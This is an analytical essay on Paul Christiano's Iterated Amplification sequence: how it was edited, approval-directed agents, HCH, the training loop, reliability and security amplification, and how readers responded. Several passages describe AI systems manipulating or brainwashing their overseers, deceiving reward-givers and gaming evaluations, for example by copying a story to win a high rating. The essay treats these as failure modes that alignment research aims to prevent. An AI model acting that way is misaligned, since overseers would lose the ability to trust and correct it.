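The cuts also removed a useful connection between the steering problem and the next part of the sequence. In section 3, Christiano had mentioned work of his own that the steering problem motivated, including "an alternative to goal-directed behavior". This was the approval-directed agent, the subject of the next part's first essay. The forum's version lacks that sentence, and at least one later reader could not see how the steering problem connected to what followed.

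### A definition and some old forecasts

The two copies differ in how they introduce the essay's central definition, the test of whether a program is as useful as Hugh. Arbital's copy has the ungrammatical "as useful than Hugh", while the forum's version has "more useful than Hugh".

The sentence is now grammatical, but its definition is wrong. A program that can stand in for Hugh at little extra cost is at least about as useful as he is, but passing the test does not show that it is more useful. A careful reader can recover the meaning, because a few lines earlier, in both copies, Christiano says he will define "as useful for X as Hugh". The two copies may come from different drafts, in which case the error could be older than the sequence. Either way, the error is in the version that the forum presented as the place to start.

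Christiano also did not update the essay. It still gives "Will a third party win the US presidency in 2016?" as an example of a question for an AI to answer, which made sense in 2014 but not two years after the election. He kept the argument that the steering problem might be surprisingly difficult, and did not add the qualifications from his original announcements.

The forecasts are another example. In the 2014 essay, Christiano wrote that people "probably won't reproduce human abilities in the next few decades". Three posts later, in an essay from 2016, he put the chance of "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, at more than 10 per cent. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the second is more urgent.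 A reader who took the posts as one work might wonder which he believed in 2018. The essays' dates help to explain the difference, but they appear only at the end of each essay.

### Old notes in "Approval-directed agents"

Christiano kept the whole argument of the essay on approval-directed agents, including a section whose conclusions he had already withdrawn.

The changes to the title and opening are small. Arbital's copy is titled *Approval directed agents*, and the forum's is "Approval-directed agents", although the notice under the preceding post had announced it as "Approval-directed agents: overview". A new note at the top places the essay in the second part of the sequence and repeats the introduction from the contents page. The running text is very close to Arbital's, apart from a heading for the section on black-box search and two notes in brackets.

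In the longer note, Christiano withdrew his doubts about black-box search, referred readers to the blog by its old name and said he hoped to publish a clear presentation of the newer work by the end of 2016. The essay went up on the forum almost two years after that date, and the sequence was the attempt at that presentation. Christiano left the note unchanged, though a sentence pointing to the later posts would have been more helpful than the old plan.

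The other note matters more to how one should read the essay. Christiano had described three ways a programmer might define Hugh's approval, depending on the kind of AI available. The programmer could put the question in ordinary language, define approval mathematically, or teach the AI from labelled examples. He felt least comfortable with learning from examples, and wrote that he would not want to use it when the stakes were high. In the note, he says he now thinks it is possible to work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that these most resemble the case of learning from examples.

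So the case he had treated most warily became the most important one for his later work. Readers learn this from the note, but the discussion below it still has its 2014 tone.

Christiano could have avoided some of this by choosing one of his later versions, *Abstract approval-direction* or *Concrete approval-directed agents*, but the sequence includes neither. He did not explain why he chose the 2014 essay. He may have preferred it because it introduces Hugh and Arthur more gradually, and the next essay, on bootstrapping, uses both characters.

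### References to a different order

The bootstrapping essay shows how well the old material could fit the sequence. Christiano begins it by observing that approval-directed behaviour works best with a very smart overseer, and asks where to find one. The question follows naturally from reading about Hugh and Arthur, and is the kind of link he had promised in the preface. He did not have to add it for the sequence, because he had written the two essays three weeks apart in December 2014.

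Where he changed the order of the essays, their references to earlier posts no longer matched. "Prosaic AI alignment" mentions a risk he had described "in my last post", that AI might become a destructive technology comparable to nuclear weapons. On the blog, the phrase referred to his last post before November 2016. In the sequence, the preceding post is "An unaligned benchmark", which was written sixteen months later and describes how a particular AI design could go wrong.

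"Benign model-free RL" also contains references that do not fit the sequence. Christiano opens it by recalling three research areas from his "last post", but the previous post in the sequence is Cotra's summary. He was probably referring to the essay that became "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", which appears in the next part. According to a note near the top, the post overlaps extensively with another on ALBA, an earlier version of the scheme, but the sequence does not include that other post. Christiano also names meta-execution as his current preferred method of amplification, but that was as of March 2017, and the essay on meta-execution comes twelve posts later, at the end of the sequence.

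The vocabulary varies in the same way. Throughout "Benign model-free RL", Christiano writes of "AI control", a term he had since given up. In a postscript to "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", written for his blog in April 2018, he explains that he had followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using "the AI control problem", and that he changed to "alignment" after some people expressed concern about the older term. The two terms also differ slightly in meaning, since control could include locking an AI in a secure box, while alignment means avoiding a conflict of preferences in the first place. The postscript comes before "Benign model-free RL" in the sequence, so people reading in order will have seen the explanation by the time they reach that essay.

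Christiano left even more of the informality in *Corrigibility*, his 2017 essay on AI systems that help people to correct them and keep control of them. It still begins with the warning "rambling", and still describes one kind of preference as "very easy to implement in 2017". In a postscript comparing his views with Yudkowsky's, Christiano discusses an Arbital article and adds in brackets that he assumes Yudkowsky wrote it. Evidently he either did not go back to check or did not think the remark worth removing. None of this makes the argument harder to follow, and some readers may have liked the reminder that they were reading a researcher's working notes.

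One unrevised passage affects the argument. Christiano used "benign" for an AI that acts in accordance with its users' preferences, and he had often argued that each round of amplification and distillation would keep the AI benign. In *Corrigibility*, he wrote that he "should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity". He thought corrigibility was safer to rely on because it tolerates small errors. An AI that only roughly understands what its overseer wants will still know that the overseer wants it to understand better.

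"Benign model-free RL" comes two posts after this correction, but Christiano wrote it three months earlier. Its first main claim is that every agent in the series will be benign, which he supports with the kind of step-by-step argument he later revised. Readers who follow the sequence in order see the correction before the uncorrected claim, with no note connecting them. But those who take the preface's advice and start with "The scheme" see only the uncorrected claim, in the post Christiano recommended as the general outline of his method.

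## How does the sequence explain iterated amplification?

Christiano first describes the training method in the third part of the sequence. He prepares for it in the second part with four essays, starting with an AI guided by one person's approval.

### Acting on approval

Arthur, the approval-directed agent of the 2014 essay, takes whichever action it expects Hugh to rate highest, so the less capable of the two limits its decisions. An ideal chess player makes good moves, while Arthur makes moves it expects Hugh to think are good. A weak Arthur will misjudge what Hugh would think, and a weak Hugh will rate some brilliant moves poorly, so Arthur will avoid them even when it can see that they win.

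In return, Hugh gets an assistant with little reason to work against him. Christiano contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximise its future reward. If a person hands out that reward, the agent has a motive to deceive or coerce them. Arthur predicts the rating of its immediate action and doesn't try to raise later ratings, so it gains nothing by manipulating Hugh. Arthur would also change its own reasoning, or even accept a different overseer, if Hugh approved of the change, whereas a goal-directed AI with the wrong goal or a bad theory of how to make decisions might never correct the mistake.

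Hugh still has to choose his ratings with care. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh has rated a fatal accident and a needless delay as equally bad. He could fix this by making the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. With illustrative ratings of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for a collapse, driving would still score 0.99, so Arthur would wait.

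A more serious worry is that Hugh may be wrong about the action he rates highest. A powerful enough computer could simulate Hugh reading a description of every possible action and turning a dial to show his approval. If it searched through enough descriptions, it would eventually find one that confuses or brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

Christiano's partial answer was that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Arthur would then look for an action in ways that Hugh approves of, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. This can't apply to every step, because a program's low-level operations, such as moving data between registers, don't depend on anyone's approval. Even an unintelligent search could also find an action that fools Hugh if it ran for long enough. The better protection is for Hugh to be smarter than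 whatever process comes up with the actions.

### Bootstrapping and HCH

In the next essay, Christiano proposed making Hugh smarter by letting him use Arthur. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. The process would continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the agents.

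He thought this needed surprisingly little machinery. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action if asked. While working out his rating, Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur, which Hugh also oversees, again with Arthur's help. Nobody has to write out this infinite regress, because Arthur can learn it from examples. At random times, someone actually asks Hugh to rate a proposed action, and Arthur trains on his answers. Arthur is little help to Hugh at first, but as it improves, the two together give better ratings, and Arthur learns from those.

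*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes the ideal version of this regress, a hypothetical machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Christiano, who posted as paulfchristiano, named it HCH, a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. If Hˣ means "Hugh with access to X", then HCH is an X for which X = Hˣ. Christiano called it the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

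One reader, Richard Kennaway, could not see how the recursion ever produced an answer. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and nobody ever works out the answer. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. Hugh could answer the questions he can manage and split the others into smaller ones. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three lemmas, and ask the machine for each lemma separately. The copy working on the first lemma might need three simpler ones, and a copy further down would find one it could prove outright. Each copy then passes its proof back up. Because the copies communicate only through these questions and answers, they might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches.

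Even with a sensible strategy, the equation X = Hˣ may have more than one solution. The user cousin_it suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy of Hugh receives this answer and passes it on, the definition is satisfied. Christiano agreed that specifying Hugh does not determine what HCH is when questions can lead back to themselves. He wouldn't count on a training method to avoid a bad solution by luck, and thought somebody would have to work to rule it out.

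People also disagree about how much such a tree could do. Cousin_it proposed a limited version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion people, or some three million years of work. paulfchristiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, especially if people could pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

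Each person in the tree starts fresh and knows only what fits in a question and its answers, whereas one person working for three million years could keep building on what they had learned. HCH is much more capable than Hugh only if hard thinking can be divided among people in this way, which is the assumption Ought was testing.

Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano defined versions that are possible to implement. The first uses a prediction algorithm P to train a system that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same system. Using P to predict HCH directly would generally be better, but the first version is easier to implement because an experimenter can watch a real person consult a real program and train on the result. In a second version, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for outputs that the assisted person will rate highly. In a third, participants in a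 market bet on what the person will say.

None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that the reinforcement learning version could probably match its underlying algorithm, and that the other two probably could not. He saw a tension between capability and safety. If Hugh refuses to read anything that might mislead him, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but will be less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could get a system that is both safe and capable.

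### The training loop

In "Benign model-free RL", Christiano put these ideas into the form of a training procedure. "Model-free" means that the AI does not build an explicit model of its surroundings to plan with. The loop goes as follows:

1. Begin with a human expert, H, whose judgments are benign but slow to obtain.
2. Use H's judgments to build a reward function, and train an agent, A, on it. A is less capable than H but runs much faster.
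3. Let H deliberate for, say, an hour and consult A thousands of times along the way. Christiano wrote Hᴬ for this combination, which he hoped would be much smarter than A alone.
4. Put Hᴬ in H's place as overseer, train a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable, and go back to the third step with A⁺.

The second and fourth steps are distillation, and the third is amplification. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree of consultations that the newest agent imitates. Although the description relies on a person, Christiano thought it fairly likely that a working version would start from some simple core of corrigible reasoning instead of a human.

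The procedure has three replaceable parts: amplification, reward learning and robustness. Reward learning turns an overseer's judgments into a reward that an agent can train on. Robustness keeps the agent benign in situations unlike its training, though it may be incompetent in them. Christiano did not tie the scheme to a particular method for any of the three, and argued only that working versions of all of them might be enough. This makes the outline hard to refute, because if one amplification method fails, another might still work. It also leaves most of the work to be done. He expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either amplification or distillation, but did not know which.

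Unlike most of the earlier essays, this one estimates the overhead of safe training. Christiano wanted that overhead, as a fraction of the total, to shrink towards zero as the algorithms improved. His estimate adds the slowdown from reward learning and robust training to the overhead of consulting the overseer. The second term is how often training consults the overseer, multiplied by the resources a call to the overseer takes relative to a call to the agent. He said he would be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. In this example, a call to the overseer takes a thousand times the resources of a call to the agent, but training consults the overseer only once for every ten thousand uses of the agent, so consulting it adds 10%.

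A whole series of agents could need far more training than this. If every agent needed the same amount, a series of ten would need ten times as much as one. Christiano suggested that the earlier agents might need less training because they are less capable. If each took 20 per cent as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together would add only 25 per cent to the final agent's training time.

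He also described merging the series into a single agent that helps to judge its own training. He thought this was more practical and closer to how people train AI systems, but it has a danger that the series avoids. The agent could influence the rewards to favour manipulation, which would then teach it to manipulate further. To prevent this, H could sometimes judge without the agent's help, or consult an older copy of it. Either remedy brings back some of the separate stages that the merger was supposed to remove.

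### The key hopes

In the preface, Christiano based iterated amplification on three "key hopes":

- An overseer who is smarter than the agent in training can safely provide the training objective through its own judgment.
- Reinforcement learning can succeed with very sparse feedback, so the overseer can be very expensive to run.
- A team of aligned agents may be smarter than any individual agent while remaining aligned.

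If all three hold, the argument works like mathematical induction. It starts with an aligned human. At each later stage, a team of the smartest agents trained so far is smarter than any of its members and still aligned, by the third hope. By the first hope, this team can safely judge a slightly smarter successor, and the second makes the team practical to use. The successor is then also aligned, and copies of it can form the next team.

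If the first hope fails, the new agent may learn to please the overseer in ways the overseer would reject on a closer look, and every agent trained afterwards inherits the fault. If the second fails, the reasoning still holds, but the oversight takes too many resources for anyone to use, and developers who skip it will move ahead.

The third hope can fail in two ways. The team may be no smarter than its members, in which case it cannot oversee an agent more capable than they are, and progress stops. This is disappointing but not dangerous. The worse failure is that the team becomes smarter but its combined behaviour drifts away from what its members individually want. That team would look like a suitable overseer and would train the next agent to share its faults.

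The argument also depends on each round of training producing an agent only slightly smarter than the team judging it. If the agent were much smarter, the first hope would no longer apply. With separate agents, developers can keep each increase small. Christiano noted that this is harder with the merged version, where a single agent learns continuously.

The argument also assumes that each stage fully preserves alignment. Christiano warned in "Benign model-free RL" that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of error could grow exponentially from stage to stage.

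### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The third part ends with a comparison to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network quickly suggests promising moves for a position. A search procedure then uses the network many times to explore how the game might continue, and picks a better move than the network would have alone. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice directly. The improved network strengthens the search, which then produces better moves for the network to learn from.

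In AlphaGo Zero, the search is a form of amplification and the training is a form of distillation, so the system is good evidence that this kind of loop can work in practice. It started from random play, and its network repeatedly learned from the results of a much slower process without the gains running out early. Christiano thought iterated amplification described the most natural way to train powerful systems with current techniques, and that people would quite likely arrive at it without reading his work.

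The comparison is much less informative about the tasks Christiano cared about. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program can check its judgment against the result of each game, but nobody has such a check for a policy proposal or a research plan. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes its method as closely related to Expert Iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, but without an external reward function. The method must instead rely on how well it breaks the problem down. Looking further ahead is also known to help in Go, while nobody had shown that consulting more assistants keeps helping with open-ended questions. And since AlphaGo Zero only had to win, its success is no evidence that a loop of this kind preserves anyone's intentions.

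### How errors grow, and how voting can shrink them

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a person answers each question by consulting ten copies of the current agent. After one round, the new agent imitates a person who consults the original agent ten times. In the second round, the person consults ten copies of this new agent, each of which stands in for ten consultations of the original, for a total of a hundred. After n rounds, the agent imitates a tree with about 10ⁿ consultations at the bottom, though no round requires more than ten actual calls per question.

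Now suppose that each of the ten copies independently gives a bad answer 1 per cent of the time, and that one bad answer makes the overall answer bad. All ten are good with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, so the first round fails about 9.6 per cent of the time. If the next agent learns to imitate this process exactly, it fails just as often. A second round, using ten copies of that agent, then fails about 63 per cent of the time, and a third almost always.

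Reliability amplification means using several copies of an agent to build a system that fails less often than any single copy. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent.

Voting on each smaller question reduces errors more than voting on the final answer. If a person runs the whole ten-question step three times and votes on the final answers, the thirty calls reduce the failure rate from 9.6 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. This is still worse than the original 1 per cent, so errors would keep growing. If the person instead uses thirty calls to put each of the ten smaller questions to three copies, each vote fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the whole step fails about 0.3 per cent of the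 time.

| Round | Failure rate without voting | Failure rate with three votes on each smaller question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 0.0002% |

Voting at the lower level makes the agents more reliable as they become more capable, but only if the starting agent makes few enough errors. With ten questions and three votes on each, the break-even error rate is about 3.5 per cent. An agent that errs more often becomes less reliable with every round, and needs more votes or fewer questions per step.

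The table makes the method look better than it is. It assumes that distillation adds no errors. It also assumes that answers are as easy to compare as numbers, but three good essays on the same subject will never match word for word, so someone or something must judge which of them agree. Finally, it assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of the same trained network may well make the same mistakes. If every copy gives the same wrong answer to a tenth of all questions, a vote of three has the same 10 per cent error rate as a single copy, and adding more copies does not lower it.

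### When something looks for the errors

Security amplification deals with failures that someone or something provokes. Suppose an agent goes badly wrong on one question in a billion. Ordinary users who ask it a million unrelated questions have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing the failure. An attacker who finds the right question can produce it every time, and can give the same question to every copy that votes. Security against such an attacker depends on how hard the bad questions are to find, and hardly at all on the average error rate.

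Even without a human attacker, training may find a blind spot in the overseer, because reinforcement learning tries many outputs and strengthens those that earn high ratings. This is the same problem as with the simulated Hugh and his dial, except that a team of assistants takes Hugh's place. A brainwashing answer that spreads through HCH would be another case, because each copy that accepts it passes it to the copy above.

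A smart overseer who could inspect the agent's reasoning might catch it planning to deceive. Inspection helps less if the agent has no such plan. Training may favour a line of thought about an unrelated subject because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, and an overseer looking for hostile intentions would find none.

Security amplification therefore aims to use many calls to a vulnerable agent to build a system whose bad inputs are harder to find. Meta-execution, the subject of the last post, is Christiano's candidate for doing this while also increasing capability. It breaks a task into very small steps and gives each copy of the agent only a little information at a time, with references to anything larger, so no single copy would see the whole of a long, manipulative text. This is more demanding than ordinary delegation. The ten-level tree gave each person a day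 to think, which already seemed too short to some readers, and meta-execution would require useful thinking to be possible in much smaller steps.

### What remained unsolved

Christiano called the components discussed under "What needs doing" the "black boxes" of iterated amplification. The posts in that section describe what someone would have to invent to build them.

The reward engineering problem is to turn an overseer's judgment into a reward that leads the agent to do what the overseer wants. A smarter overseer does not solve it, because the agent may have information about its own work that the overseer lacks. For example, an agent that has to write an original story could copy one the overseer has never read and earn a high rating.

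The overseer could reward an action only if it can see in advance why the action is good. This is safer, but the agent then has no incentive to use knowledge that the overseer lacks, and will lose out to less cautious systems that do use it. The overseer could instead wait and reward good results. The agent could then use everything it knows, but it might take actions whose results only look good. To avoid this choice, the overseer needs access to what the agent knows when it judges an action. Christiano called the problem of providing this access informed oversight.

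Christiano argued that, under three conditions, the agents would eventually match the best that the learning algorithm could produce by any method. First, for every level of ability below the maximum, capability amplification must turn some agent below that level into a team above it, or the loop will get permanently stuck there. Second, a better agent must make at least as good a team as a worse one. Third, training must preserve whatever the overseer and the learning algorithm can both do.

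He acknowledged that the argument oversimplifies capability. Two agents often have different strengths, with neither better overall, so there are many possible thresholds to cross. A skill that people learn only through years of practice, and cannot teach in short messages, might lie beyond one of them.

An agent that performs very well on average can still fail catastrophically in rare situations, where a catastrophe is a failure too serious to allow even once. If an agent fails this way in one situation out of a million, a hundred thousand random training situations have less than a 10 per cent chance of including the failure, so training will probably never correct it. In "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", Christiano considered three ways to reduce this risk: searching deliberately for situations that make the agent fail and training on them, trying to prove that the agent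 stays within certain limits, and studying its internal workings for signs of trouble.

Christiano did not claim that any of these was ready. In "Benign model-free RL", he called robustness probably the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme, and he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". That March 2017 estimate covered only model-free reinforcement learning. An AI that plans extensively with an explicit model of the world would need a separate solution, which he considered a likely sticking point.

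## Did the sequence make the agenda clearer and more coherent?

Comments on Christiano's sequence suggest that it helped some readers understand the research agenda, usually in combination with other explanations, but that its opening essays never connected very well with the rest of the argument. This evidence comes only from comment threads and later guides, so it may miss readers who understood everything and had little reason to write, and especially those who gave up early.

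### The opening problem

The first essay, *The steering problem*, puzzled some readers. Rohin Shah, who compiled the *Value Learning* sequence, liked that Christiano asked how to put AI capabilities to good use instead of setting them against safety. But Shah thought that an argument about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, needed another step. Since Christiano started from human-level abilities, he would have to show either that weaker systems are unlikely to be a great threat or that his solutions would work for them too. Shah found neither argument in the essay and worried that he had misunderstood its motivation, but nobody answered him there.

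Another reader was confused by the definition of usefulness. Christiano had compared every project that uses Hugh with a project that uses the program, and the reader wondered why he didn't simply ask whether the program could do the task. Christiano replied that this is the usual way to define "more useful than" in computer science. Knowing that some way of using the program exists doesn't help if nobody can find it. Under his definition, anyone who can find a way to do the task with Hugh can also find a way to do it with the program. Readers without a background in computer science probably needed this explanation, but Christiano gave it only in the comments.

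Ben Pace got much more out of the essay and nominated it for LessWrong's review of posts from 2018. He wrote that it had first made him feel he understood what motivated Christiano's research, and that of many others. Around 2020 or 2021, a LessWrong user called Rafael Harth asked him to explain why he liked it. Harth had read the whole sequence, and much of it twice, but was still confused about the structure of the first part. He thought the steering problem was similar to the problem of making an AI try to do what people want, but with stronger assumptions about the AI. Since he thought the rest of the sequence was about that other problem, he couldn't see why Christiano had introduced the steering problem.

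Pace answered that, in the essay, Christiano explains a difficulty civilisation is likely to face, turns it into a clear open problem and argues that it is important and urgent. Pace thought the sequence's other essays did not engage with the bigger picture in the same way.

The motivation seemed trivial to Harth. Most ways of training an AI are obviously "outer-misaligned", meaning that the training objective does not capture what people want. A method that might avoid this, and might also work for very capable systems, is reason enough to take it seriously. But the essay did not seem to him to be connected to the method. Iterated amplification trains a system from the ground up, whereas the steering problem is about what to do with a system that already performs at human level.

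Pace replied that "outer alignment" had no name or write-up when the sequence came out. So Harth found the motivation obvious partly because he had a concept that earlier readers lacked. Pace believed that many more people understood Christiano's work at a basic level than three years before. He credited the sequence, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* by Alex Zhu, writing by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Christiano's later essay "What Failure Looks Like", and other people's LessWrong posts. Harth said that this made him feel like a student who thinks he can debate the professor after five minutes of research, but that it would be a really good sign if the subject had become more accessible.

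Pace was on the team that ran the forum and had arranged the sequence, so he had some interest in its success. He gave generous credit to other work, including Zhu's FAQ, which came out before the sequence. That makes his account more believable, but readers can't tell from it how much the sequence contributed.

Harth was largely right about the structure. On the contents page, Christiano introduces the first part as a clarification of the problem that iterated amplification is meant to solve, but the first essay starts with black boxes that already have Hugh's abilities. Christiano also assumes that each box comes with a well-defined contract, a precise statement of what it will do. This assumption rules out the possibility that training has given the box goals of its own, which is one of the main dangers that the later essays on distillation address.

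A patient reader could still work out the connection. One of the black boxes is a reinforcement learner that pursues its reward as effectively as Hugh would. Its owner has to choose a reward that leads to useful behaviour, and an overseer faces much the same task in each round of distillation. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, is another attempt at the steering problem, since he turns an ability to predict Hugh's ratings into helpful actions. In the opening essay, Christiano also asks for solutions that work far beyond human ability and are nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems. He later wanted the same from iterated amplification.

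None of this is explicit in the sequence. When Christiano abridged the essay, he cut the sentence linking the steering problem to approval-directed agents. Hugh's role also changes without comment. At first he is the standard a program has to match, but a few posts later he is the overseer who rates an AI's actions.

Pace accepted that the essay assumes human-level performance and that much of iterated amplification does not. He still thought someone who read only the sequence would learn from the essay that "useful" is much harder to define than most tasks. His view supports the claim that the essay helped people understand the agenda's purpose, but it leaves Harth's complaint about the argument unanswered. Harth suspected he had expected a closer link to the scheme than Christiano intended.

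### The meaning of "alignment"

The first essay's target, a program as useful as a well-motivated human, requires both good intentions and ability. In the second essay, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", Christiano defines alignment by intentions alone. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An aligned assistant might buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Learning more about the operator would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

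Shah explained the definition by comparing two ways of dividing the problem of building AI that does what people want. Researchers often defined the behaviour they wanted and then looked for a way to obtain it, which Shah called the definition–optimisation split. Christiano's approach was to first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah called this the motivation–competence split.

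Shah preferred the second split, partly because he thought it put the most urgent difficulty into one part. An AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. People also sometimes manage to have good motives towards each other, while nobody can work out the ideal behaviour for another person's goals. Shah hoped, too, that a slightly imperfect motive would not produce the terrible results that a slightly wrong definition can when a powerful system optimises for it. The second split also leaves room for the AI to interact with the person and learn what they want as it goes along.

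Shah also listed some disadvantages. The new split was informal, whereas researchers had a precise mathematical theory of agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Few people had worked on the motivation approach, so nobody knew whether it would produce useful results. Many researchers would argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximiser anyway.

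Oliver Habryka called Shah's comment the best concise argument he had read for building something other than a utility maximiser. Another reader later nominated the essay for LessWrong's review mainly because of this comment. Some of the clarity people found in the sequence therefore came from the comments, where Shah restated Christiano's idea in more familiar terms.

Wei Dai also thought Shah's explanation was really good, but he objected to the priorities that came with it. The narrow definition moved some problems he considered crucial and urgent from "alignment" to "competence", where they looked less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might still corrupt its users by giving them power faster than their moral thinking could develop, or by persuading them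 with a wrong philosophical argument.

Dai also thought MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense before Christiano did. On Arbital, the term covered the whole subject of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. If Christiano said he was optimistic about alignment, a reader who knew the broader meaning might think he expected a much larger problem to be easy. Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad subject and calling Christiano's part "motivation".

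Christiano answered that he had adopted the term "alignment" in 2017 after an email discussion with people from MIRI, one of whom had suggested it as a replacement for "control". He believed most people who used the word were already talking about pointing an AI in the right direction, so they should keep it. He thought the broad definition included almost anything that could make the future go well. For instance, if an AI helped people avoid a disaster in a physics experiment, the physics would count as alignment research.

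He conceded part of Dai's point. In the essay he had written that he liked a broader definition less because it included many subproblems he considered much less urgent. He now said he should not have written this, because it is bad to use a definition to lower the priority of other people's research. He also did not think alignment in his sense was obviously more important than the problems Dai had raised, but he still wanted to discuss the two separately because they would probably need different methods.

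Christiano also admitted that he should have updated the essay before it ran again in the sequence. LessWrong users had already discussed the definition in April 2018, seven months before the forum republished the essay, and he had more or less settled on a compromise that included ways of coping with an AI that is trying to do the wrong thing, such as keeping it in a secure environment. People who read only the essay would not have known about the compromise. When Dai asked for a list of the problems that the narrow definition leaves out, Christiano gave a partial one in the comments. It included the risks that AI would help small groups gain power and that it would speed up physical technology more than diplomacy or philosophy.

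Part of the disagreement was verbal. Christiano used "what H wants" to mean something like H's considered wishes, whereas Dai had taken it to mean whatever H currently wanted. Dai agreed that this explained a big part of the difference, but said other readers would probably make the same mistake. Christiano later settled on "intent alignment" for the narrow meaning, which removes some of the ambiguity, though readers who start with the sequence still see the old term first.

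The argument was also about whether the definition applies to iterated amplification at all. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. The imitation can put questions to a superintelligent system, and it carelessly asks one that sets the system working towards a harmful end, and the world is destroyed. Shah called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor expected the result. When Dai asked about the two systems together, Shah said that the combination had no single motivation, but that if he had to choose, he would call the disaster a failure of motivation.

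But Dai pointed out that HCH is also made up of many agents, so the definition might not apply to it either. Christiano thought it made sense to say what a group is trying to do as long as its members act coherently, and Shah roughly agreed. Dai doubted that HCH would always be coherent. The person at the top might make the mistake of asking for an approximation of the user's utility function, then asking which action would maximise it. The system would then be pursuing that approximation rather than what the user wants, even though nobody in it meant any harm.

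This problem is more serious for the sequence than the choice of a word, because Christiano's third key hope depends on teams of aligned agents remaining aligned. Readers can't judge whether that is realistic without knowing what it means for a team to be aligned, and the essay that defines the term uses a single assistant as its example.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who favours mathematical guarantees of safety, thought the definition was unclear even for one AI. Suppose an AI infers what its user wants from the user's behaviour, but makes such bad assumptions about people that it ends up with entirely the wrong goal. Kosoy asked whether it is still trying to do what the user wants. Shah thought it was not, at least as she had described the case, though he could see why the boundary was fuzzy.

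### Chi Nguyen's guide

People kept asking basic questions after the sequence ended. LessWrong's index of posts about Christiano's proposal includes one from March 2019 in which Dai asked what was wrong with his own analogies for understanding iterated amplification and informed oversight. In September 2019 the user riceissa asked how the various recursive approaches to alignment differ, and in May 2020 how iterated amplification exceeds human abilities, which is the main purpose of the method. Some of the people asking may not have read the sequence, and an agenda with more readers will attract more questions, so these posts don't prove that the sequence had failed. The index also lists earlier attempts to resolve similar confusions, including an April 2018 post titled "My confusions with Paul's Agenda".

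*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, by Chi Nguyen, is the most detailed of the later explanations. She wrote it during a 2019 summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and published it in August 2020 without updating it. She believed no existing resource was both complete and easy to understand. In her view, the sequence could be "quite difficult to understand", while Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but didn't explain where they fit in the agenda.

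Nguyen had no background in computer science, machine learning or AI safety, and spent about four weeks on the project, so she was not quite the reader Christiano had in mind in his preface. But she wrote partly for other people in her position, who wanted to assess the agenda without working on it.

She began with a seven-sentence summary, then explained the danger from powerful AI systems whose mistakes people do not understand. Next she described the kind of safety Christiano wanted, and only then the training method. She also moved the AlphaGo Zero comparison earlier and used it as a worked example before introducing HCH. One reader who had read about the program before without entirely understanding it wrote that with her description they "got it immediately".

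Nguyen also gave a simple way to think about each round of training. If a system has ability X, amplification raises it to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d. A round is worthwhile only if a is greater than d. Treating ability as a single number is a large simplification, but the notation makes clear that distillation loses some ability in exchange for speed.

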